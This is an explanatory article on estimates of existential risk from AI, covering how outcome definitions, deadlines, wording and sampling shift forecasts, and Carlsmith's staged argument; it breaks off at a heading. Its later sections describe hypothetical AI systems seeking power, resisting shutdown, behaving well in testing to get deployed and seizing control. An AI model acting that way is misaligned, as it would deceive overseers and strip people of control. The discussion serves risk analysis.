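# Is the existential risk from AI above one percent? Why estimates differ and how to report them to policymakers

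## What the one-percent question asks

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future in some other way. No such event has happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. Estimates from researchers, forecasters and company leaders range from far below one percent to nearly one hundred percent. The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above ten percent.

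The question "Is the risk above one percent?" has no answer until someone specifies an outcome, a deadline and a cause. Public estimates, informally called P(doom), often leave these out. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) told Axios readers that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The campaign group PauseAI, which collects these estimates in its *List of p(doom) values*, warns that the people listed use different definitions and often give no time horizon.

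### Which outcome

Extinction, the death of all humans, is the narrowest outcome that forecasters consider. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the word strictly, so a disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), domain experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) estimated the probabilities of long-run dangers. According to *The Extinction Tournament* (Alexander, 2023), the XPT defined extinction as a population below 5,000. If only 3,000 people survived a disaster, humanity would be extinct under the XPT's definition but not under the strict one.

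Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any unrecoverable collapse, and many philosophers define it more broadly still. Toby Ord's widely used definition is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) points out that this also covers lasting stagnation and dystopia. When the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" circulated in September 2026, Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could possibly be similarly bad. The philosopher Hilary Greaves had already given examples in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023): a war or pandemic that leaves a small population at subsistence level, with advanced technology never re-emerging, and a totalitarian regime that uses technology to control the whole world permanently.

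The hard case for this definition is permanent disempowerment without deaths. Suppose AI systems run the economy and the state, and people live in comfort but can never again change the direction of events. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, while granting that one can question this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, uses a definition that excludes the comfortable scenario. This forecasting study brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger, and it needed a checkable criterion. It defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", which meant world output under $1 trillion a year, or a population under one million, for at least a million years.

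Permanence is also hard to verify. Greaves observes that someone judging a global takeover soon after it happened could not be certain that it would last. If the catastrophe fell short of extinction, survivors might therefore not know whether the forecast event had occurred.

Global catastrophe is the easiest of these outcomes to check. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines it as a disaster in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the time die within five years. With a population of eight billion, that is more than 800 million deaths. The Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan are the borderline cases. Alexander notes that each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over a few decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would count.

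Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so anyone who puts the probability of extinction above one percent must also put existential catastrophe above one percent, but the reverse does not follow. Existential and global catastrophes overlap, but neither category contains the other. A plague that kills 15% of humanity and leaves the rest to rebuild is only a global catastrophe, and disempowerment without bloodshed is at most an existential one.

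### By when, and from what cause

A probability also needs a time frame. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) recalls that the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock remedied vague predictions by tying each one to an objective measure and a date. Dates can easily change when a forecast is restated. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", but Shendruk (2026), in the critical essay *Stop trusting the extinction math*, restated the forecast as "by 2030", which cuts the period from ten years to about four and makes the claim much bolder.

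A survey from May and June 2026 shows how far the deadline can move the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, for the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe. Respondents gave conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 follows a given course. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered as follows:

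| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, the same panel's estimate is below, at or above one percent, depending only on the column. An overall figure would have to weight the scenarios by likelihood, and forecasters disagree about that too.

The estimate also depends on which causes are counted. Given rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any source and 10% from AI. The gap was wider with slow progress, where the median expert attributed only about 30% of the total risk to AI. At that share, a forecaster who put the total risk at 2% would put the risk from AI at 0.6%, and could truthfully report a figure above or below one percent. It is also not always clear whether a catastrophe should be attributed to AI. If a terrorist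 group makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help, one person will blame the group and another the chatbot. Some LEAP respondents thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a disaster without it was hard to imagine, while others saw nuclear war or a natural pandemic as a large danger in its own right.

Changing the outcome and the deadline together can raise a sceptic's estimate above one percent without any change in the sceptic's beliefs. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptical group's median for an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12%. The same group gave 30% when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of harms that included a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being. The concerned group gave 20% to the first question and 40% to the second. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that estimates with different endpoints or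 horizons cannot be combined directly. An average of these four numbers, for example, would not be the probability of any defined outcome.

### What kind of probability this is

A fair coin tossed a thousand times will land heads about five hundred times. The probability of heads, one half, matches a frequency that anyone can check.

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of having an accident next year by counting accidents among similar drivers. That set of past cases is called the reference class. It could cover all drivers in the same city, or only those of the same age with the same type of car, and the estimate changes with the choice. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that it might change by around 20%, which an insurer can tolerate.

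The probability of human extinction from AI cannot be calculated from past frequencies, because there is no series of similar centuries to count. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this lack of precedent as a matter of degree. No country had tried to leave the euro, but a Greek exit could still be compared to other failed negotiations or forced changes of currency. They do not think AI extinction has such close comparisons. In their view, proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution do not bear on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

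The remaining interpretation is subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly someone believes a claim on the evidence they have. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an explainer from an online encyclopedia, gives the example of a coin that has been flipped and slapped against the wrist. The coin has already landed heads or tails, so "50%" describes the ignorance of the person who has not looked, who should be willing to bet on heads at even odds. People can be uncertain in the same way about an event that will happen once or never. Someone who gives extinction a probability of one percent is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of a hundred.

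The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes a person's degree of confidence from the degree to which the evidence supports a claim, and both from physical chance, such as the chance that a radium atom decays. A forecaster can honestly report their confidence and still have poor evidence. The title of the XPT's published report, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), identifies its numbers as degrees of confidence. Such numbers can be wildly wrong even when they obey the rules of probability. Those rules do rule out some mistakes, such as thinking extinction is more likely by 2030 than by 2050, since the later deadline includes the earlier one.

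### Above, below, and no figure at all

People in this debate argue that the risk is above one percent, that it is below one percent, or that no figure is warranted. The first two positions are rival estimates, and each needs evidence. The third is a claim about the evidence itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor defend it. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a doubter by pointing to past cases, deducing the number from a trusted theory, or asking for trust in personal judgment, but that AI extinction has no past cases and no trusted theory to draw on.

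It is tempting to go from "nobody can justify ten percent" to "so the risk is tiny". That does not follow. Suppose a stranger holds out a sealed sack of marbles and asks whether more than one in a hundred are red. "I have no basis for a figure" is a sensible reply. "Fewer than one in a hundred, then" is not, since it takes some knowledge of the sack to say so. If the evidence cannot support a number, it cannot support a small one. (Nor does ignorance favour a large one. A person who says that nobody knows, and therefore ten percent, has made the same slip in the other direction.)

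Narayanan and Kapoor's opening example can mislead on this point. They ask whether readers would believe them if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Readers would not, but most of them already have their own reasons to think a landing very unlikely, and those reasons make a low number feel natural. Anyone who wants to dismiss AI catastrophe in the same way needs comparably strong reasons, and would then be arguing for a figure below one percent. Narayanan and Kapoor separately argue that the published figures are too high, partly because people who find the danger plausible are more likely to enter the field. These arguments concern the direction of the error, and even if all of them are sound, they could lower an inflated ten percent only to four.

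Their conclusion about policy does not depend on the risk being low either, so someone who privately thinks the risk is high could accept it. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that an unexplained number is not a justification.

People who say in public that nobody can measure the risk often also suggest that it is high or low. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that ten percent was "not unreasonable" and added, as Harford reports, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Yann LeCun, another pioneer and a sceptic, calls any guess a wild one, according to Scribner, yet also considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Holding both views need not be a contradiction, because a person may refuse to name a single number and still accept a range, as some formal theories of probability allow. Someone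 whose range is 2% to 30% can say that the risk is above one percent, but someone whose range is 0.1% to 20% cannot say whether it is.

### Why one percent

Part of the reason for the choice is where the estimates fall. In the XPT, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, so one percent runs between the two groups. The rest is a matter of stakes. Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill:

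0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

The figure of 80 million deaths is an average over possible outcomes, not a prediction. Everyone dies in one case out of a hundred, and nobody dies from AI in the other ninety-nine. The average lets us compare a small chance of an enormous loss with a certain loss of a more familiar size. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) applies the same calculation to prevention and estimates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

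Many people hear "one percent" as "it won't happen". But one of the sceptics in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues called the overall risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". Another said that for the sceptics "a 1% risk is a high risk". So a reader who takes "below one percent" to mean "not worth attention" misreads at least some of the people who say it. How much spending a given probability justifies is a separate question about costs and benefits.

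The number of expected deaths depends as much on the outcome as on the percentage. A one percent chance of a global catastrophe that only just meets the definition gives eight million expected deaths, a tenth of the figure for extinction. A one percent chance of permanent disempowerment without deaths gives zero, although those who fear that outcome consider it harmful. The calculation also leaves out future people who would never be born. Greaves notes that philosophers disagree about how bad that would be, and for those who count it as a loss, 80 million is a severe understatement.

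Expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability, with no jump at one percent. A probability of 0.9% means 72 million expected deaths, and 1.1% means 88 million. Estimates below one percent can also differ enormously from each other, since one in a million means 8,000 expected deaths. A worried expert's estimate of 2% is four times a sceptic's estimate of 0.5%, which is itself 5,000 times an estimate of one in a million.

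## The published estimates and how the wording of a question changes them

Most of the figures in circulation come from the XPT, LEAP, and surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. The rest are numbers that well-known people have given in interviews or online.

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. Its October 2023 survey received 2,778 replies. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The main question was about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a smaller round from 2024, but the survey figures below are from 2023.

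Individuals' figures mostly reach readers second-hand, through lists like the one in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI.

| Source | Date | Sample | Outcome | Deadline | Median or stated figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | June–October 2022 | AI experts | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| XPT | June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
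| XPT | June–October 2022 | Superforecasters | Global catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Other researchers in the same survey | The same, because humans cannot control AI | None | 10% |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Other researchers in the same survey | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 100 years | 5% |
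| LEAP | May–June 2026 | AI experts | Global catastrophe from AI, if progress is slow | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP | May–June 2026 | AI experts | Global catastrophe from AI, if progress is rapid | 2100 | 10% |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Listed in 2025 | Dario Amodei | "Doom", variously defined | None | 10–25% |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Listed in 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton | "Doom", variously defined | None | 10–20% |
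| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Listed in 2025 | Yann LeCun | "Doom", variously defined | None | Below 0.01% |
| Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* | September 2026 | Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |

Ten of these twelve figures are above one percent. That count does little to settle whether the risk is above one percent, because the people who gave the figures were answering different questions, and some of the individuals had no defined question.

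Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for example, gave 10–25% as the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). That could include a collapse from which people recover. Hinton's estimate is 10–20% in the table above but 50% in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). LeCun's entry looks precise, although he considers all such figures wild guesses.

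Many public warnings contain no probability. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quoted Coxon as saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This statement specifies an outcome and a deadline, and most P(doom) figures don't specify both, but "could" is consistent with a probability of either 0.1% or 50%.

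### How the XPT produced its numbers

Forecasting tournaments usually score forecasts once the outcome is known. For extinction by 2100, the organisers would have to wait decades, and if extinction happened, no forecasters would be alive to be rewarded. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

Suppose a superforecaster puts the risk at 0.2% but expects the experts' median estimate to be 4%. The organisers can grade the second number as soon as the experts have answered, though they have no way to grade the first. If the experts' median turns out to be 3%, this superforecaster predicted it better than a colleague who expected 0.5%.

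The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that bonuses went to participants who predicted others accurately and also wrote persuasive arguments. Nobody yet knows whether these skills are an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting, and the institute wanted to test this. One weakness of the method is that participants lose no bonus money for a mistake they all share.

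Participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak evidence for the lower figures. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so participants whose own views were near the middle of the group would find it easier to predict the group's views. Participants could also have predicted well because they knew the group's opinions, without knowing much about AI.

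The tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Participants made forecasts alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. Few changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Some later blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the question had faded from memory, and described the team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. In a smaller 2023 study, participants had far more time to discuss AI and still reached little agreement, so the format is probably not the whole explanation.

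### Changing the outcome or the deadline

The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the XPT superforecasters' median forecast was 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 2.13% for a global catastrophe from AI by the same year. The same group's median was therefore below or above one percent depending on how many deaths the question specified.

The estimates rise much further when the question sets a lower threshold for harm. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds. For 18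 of the 24, they put the chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years above 10% if the world carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The XPT and LEAP threshold for a catastrophe is about 800 times as many deaths, so a reader who sees only the word "catastrophic" could easily conclude that the experts in the late-2025 study were far more alarmed than those in LEAP.

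AI Impacts' figure has the opposite problem, because readers often take it for a narrower outcome than the one respondents considered. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that when the 2023 results came out, headlines announced a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the question also covered severe and permanent disempowerment. In the *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts accepts that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is literal extinction, and it sees some evidence that the share is low. If the share is less than a fifth, the median researcher's figure for extinction alone is below one percent.

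The deadline matters as much. These are the XPT medians for extinction from AI:

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' median passes one percent by 2050, while the superforecasters' stays below it at every date in the table. Whether the two groups disagree more about the near future or the distant one depends on how one measures the disagreement. The experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100, so the relative difference shrinks at later dates. But the difference in percentage points grows, from about 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100.

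Even people close to the data can mix up outcomes. In the podcast *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalled the XPT figures for extinction from AI as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Those are the medians for extinction from any cause. The experts' median for extinction from AI was half as high, and the superforecasters' was less than half as high. The mistake therefore raises the superforecasters' estimate for AI from below one percent to one percent.

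Naming a cause in the question can also raise an estimate that it should lower. AI Impacts randomly gave its respondents one of three wordings. The general one, about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", had a median of 5%. Another covered only catastrophes that result from a human inability to control AI, and its median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause catastrophe, so the narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one. Because the wordings were assigned at random, differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the higher median. The mention of losing control probably brought a concrete danger to mind. AI Impacts treats the similarity of the answers as a sign that they are robust, and the medians are all above one percent, but the narrower question still produced a median twice as high as the general one.

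### Forecasts that depend on the pace of progress

Adding a condition to a question can also raise an estimate above one percent. The XPT superforecasters more than quadrupled their 0.38% estimate for extinction by 2100 when they assumed that AI able to match human abilities or transform the economy would arrive by 2070. Quadrupling 0.38% gives about 1.5%. A superforecaster's estimate below one percent may therefore reflect doubt about when powerful AI would arrive more than doubt about what would happen afterwards.

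LEAP's questions specified the pace of AI progress. The median expert's estimated probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, and the estimate for 2030 is more than twelve times as high. Optimists and pessimists both attributed the increase to governments and society having less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the threshold of a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

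For the first LEAP report, in late 2025, the institute asked panellists to predict what percentage of the LEAP panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The report stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. These figures are predicted shares of the panel, so they don't supply the likelihoods needed to combine the scenarios into one figure.

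A forecaster's prediction of the share of votes a scenario will receive doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks that scenario is. Someone might be nearly certain that progress will be moderate but expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid". That person's correct answer to the institute's question is 25%, even though they think rapid progress very unlikely. Another forecaster might think it quite possible that "rapid" will win, and answer 40%.

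Readers on an online forum noticed the problem, and the institute changed the report. According to the corrected version, the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. Anyone who had already weighted the catastrophe forecasts by 23% would have a number that is not a probability of catastrophe, although it looks like one. The phrase "best match" can also mislead, because a world that fits none of the scenarios well must still be assigned to one of them. Even a true probability that the rapid scenario is the best match would therefore not be the probability that everything in that scenario comes true.

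### Percentages or odds

The largest effect of wording in any of these studies comes from a test on the public that accompanied the XPT. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 5%. The researchers also asked for answers in the form "1 in X", after showing people the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median was then 1 in 30 million (about 0.000003%), which is lower by about six orders of magnitude.

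One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers are in view. People usually see percentages used for fairly open outcomes, such as elections, and long odds used for remote ones, such as winning a lottery. Someone who believes that extinction is "possible but extremely unlikely" may therefore answer 1% when asked for a percentage and one in a million when asked for odds. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement made this argument and asked whether the high estimates of AI risk might be just an artefact of the format.

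However, the test changed both the format and the examples. Another commenter suspected that the examples caused most of the fall, and suggested an experiment that would show people percentages next to rare events, or odds next to common ones such as a coin toss (1 in 2) or death in a car accident (1 in 100). Without such a study, nobody can say how much of the fall came from the "1 in X" format.

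It is also unclear whether experts would react as the public did. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller for tournament participants, because the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reply was that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, the median for extinction from AI would be about 4 in a million among superforecasters and 3 in a million among experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

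AI Impacts doubts that the problem affects its own survey much, because a respondent who believes 0.0001% and feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. That is sensible, but it does not fit the only experiment on the question. The public's median in that experiment was exactly 5% when they answered in percentages, and much lower when they answered in a different format.

The other replies are stronger. Many AI researchers answered well above 5%, and someone who writes 50% is unlikely to mean a tiny fraction of one percent. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have had more chances to compare it with other rare events, give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who have not. AI Impacts also points out that the effect has been found only once and that answers in odds are not necessarily more accurate. A person who has just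 read about lightning may also be anchored, but to a smaller number.

The superforecasters answered in percentages and still gave 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030, which is some direct evidence that the format did not stop them from giving very small numbers.

### Median or mean

On AI Impacts' general question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes. Both figures correctly summarize the same 1,321 replies.

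A small example shows how they can be so far apart. Suppose five researchers answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five:

(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 65) / 5 = 16.2%

One person's estimate makes up four-fifths of that total. If this person had said 11%, the mean would drop to about 5.4% and the median would not change.

Now suppose that the most sceptical of the five says 0.0001% instead of 0.1%. This is a thousandfold change of opinion, but the median does not move and the mean falls only from 16.22% to 16.20%. Forecasters sometimes use the geometric mean instead, which multiplies the five answers and takes the fifth root. It responds to ratios, so it falls from about 3.2% to 0.8%. In this example one sceptic, by becoming more sceptical, takes the group from above one percent to below it. (The geometric mean breaks down if anyone answers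 zero, as some XPT participants did.)

Whether to use the mean or the median depends on what the summary is for. Someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to have the correct view should use the mean, because a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 65% contributes 13 percentage points. Someone who suspects that the extreme answers are careless should prefer the median. Reports of survey results need to justify their choice but seldom do. For AI Impacts' question, both the mean and the median are above one percent, so the choice affects how alarming the result looks but not whether it exceeds one percent.

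Readers can also mistake a narrow confidence interval around a group's median for certainty about the risk. For the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from any cause by 2100, the top of the 95% confidence interval was only twice the bottom. The interval describes how much the group's median would vary across repeated samples of similar people. It does not describe how unsure each forecaster was or how far the true risk might be from all their estimates.

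### Who was asked, and who replied

The simplest way to get a high number is to ask people who are already worried. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave their audience an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, against 5% among AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference largely to the kind of person who attends such an event, but also mentions changes to the wording, the use of bands in place of free numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI between the surveys. (Researchers have even put the question to 241 AI models, with a result that is in the title of their paper, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).)

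The dispute about the AI Impacts survey concerns a less visible kind of selection, in who chose to reply. The project wrote to around 20,000 researchers in 2023, and about 15% took part. If people who worry about AI were more likely to reply, the figures are too high, but this is hard to check because the views of the other 85% are unknown.

AI Impacts responds that most people could not have known the survey would ask about risk. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress." It also offered payment, which gave people a reason to take part other than concern about AI. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit in annoyance at the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest, so committed safety researchers cannot have been a large part of the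 sample.

The most telling check is that respondents who had given those impacts "a little" or "very little" thought also had a median of 5%, so worried enthusiasts did not create the headline figure. But this also makes it harder to quote the 5% as expert judgment, because one of those two answers amounts to "I can't remember thinking about this", and a respondent who chose it was giving a first impression. AI Impacts describes the forecasts as rough estimates with little claim to reliability. It thinks their main value is to disprove the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried, and first impressions are enough to do that.

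In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 survey, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups replied at similar rates. Some known bias remains, in different directions. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so more replies from them would have raised the result.

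These checks cover traits that AI Impacts could look up, which don't include the opinions of people who never replied. Those opinions could change the result considerably. Suppose that researchers who would answer 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, which would be a serious distortion. If they made up 40% of the respondents, they would still be about 18% of all those invited.

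AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues got a median of 2% on a similar question. AI Impacts' own median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. All of these medians are above one percent.

### What remains when the questions match

The XPT offers the best comparison, because AI experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in the same format over the same months. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was still eight times the superforecasters', so wording cannot explain the gap.

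Recruitment might explain part of the difference. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long been concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to drop out before the end (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). A commenter on the announcement suggested that the experts who signed up and stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, since spending months forecasting human extinction was much odder for them than for superforecasters. Nobody tested this explanation, but only 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction from AI, so a few unusual recruits could have shifted the median.

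Part of the gap may have little to do with AI. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which suggests that some people see the world as more fragile than others do, whatever the threat. This cannot explain the whole gap, because in percentage points experts and superforecasters were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI.

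Estimates of extinction risk from AI vary more within the groups of superforecasters and AI experts than between them. Superforecasters' answers spanned many orders of magnitude, down to exactly zero. Most of the AI experts' answers fell between one in a thousand and near certainty. Both groups therefore have estimates on each side of one percent, with more of the experts above it and more of the superforecasters below.

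The disagreement also seems to grow with the severity of the outcome. In the XPT, the experts' median for extinction from any cause was six times the superforecasters' (6% against 1%), but for a global catastrophe it was only about twice as high (20% against 9%). In LEAP, where the threshold was 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage from AI, the superforecasters gave the higher figure. The panels and the causes differ, so these three results are not directly comparable. They suggest that both groups expect AI to do serious harm but disagree about whether that harm would kill everyone.

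## The case for an estimate above one percent

People who put the risk above one percent disagree widely about its size. Some would say 3%, while the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, according to Scribner, has said 99.99%. Most rely on a version of the same argument. Companies will probably build AI far more capable than people, and its goals may not be the ones its developers intended. Many goals would give it a reason to gain power and resist correction. Competition pushes developers to deploy it anyway, and people may then be unable to regain control.

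### The argument step by step

The leading AI companies say that they want to build systems able to do anything a person can do, and people who hold this position see no reason for progress to stop at human level. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, compares brains with computer hardware. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips can run at two billion cycles a second. A supercomputer can also fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It cites the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never winning a match against a professional to never losing one. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weak evidence about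 science or politics.

The second step is that training may not give an AI system the goal its developers intended. Developers train a modern system until it performs well on something they can measure, rather than writing its goals line by line. One system can pass a test because it has the intended goal, and another because a different goal produces the same behaviour in training. The difference may appear only in a situation nobody tested. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Hubinger, whose forecast set off the public argument in September 2026, also said Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

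A system with the wrong goal would be dangerous, not just useless, even if it did not hate people. Whatever its goal, it will usually do better with more money, computing power and influence, and worse if someone switches it off. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread and cannot outwit the people containing it.

Competition may lead developers to deploy such a system. A safer version may cost more or do less, which puts a careful company at a disadvantage, and once the least careful company deploys its system, the others come under pressure to follow. Some developers may also wrongly believe their system is safe, particularly if it behaves well during testing because good behaviour gets it deployed.

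The last step is the failure to recover. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents first and gives people some credit for learning from them. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and societies have largely avoided human cloning. But this kind of correction takes time, and it may fail if AI improves faster than governments can react, or if a system waits to seize power until people can no longer stop it.

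### Carlsmith's six stages

Carlsmith used the argument to estimate the risk by 2070. The estimate covers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking and persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier stages have happened.

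| Stage, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
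| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two stages at 40%, the third and fifth, lower the result most. On the third, Carlsmith thought that training might remove most power-seeking fairly easily, that ordinary testing would expose many problems, and that fear of lawsuits and regulation would discourage reckless deployment. The fifth is doubtful because AI failures could do a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and still fall far short of ending all human control.

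Carlsmith made the estimate public in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022, without listing new figures for the stages. Setting only the first two stages to 100%, which treats it as certain that companies will be able to build such systems and will want to, raises the original estimate to 9.9%.

These figures are all unstable. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every stage, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. The lowest results are therefore not clearly above one percent.

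All of these figures are for permanent disempowerment and not for death, so an estimate of extinction by this route would be lower.

### Whether long chains of stages mislead

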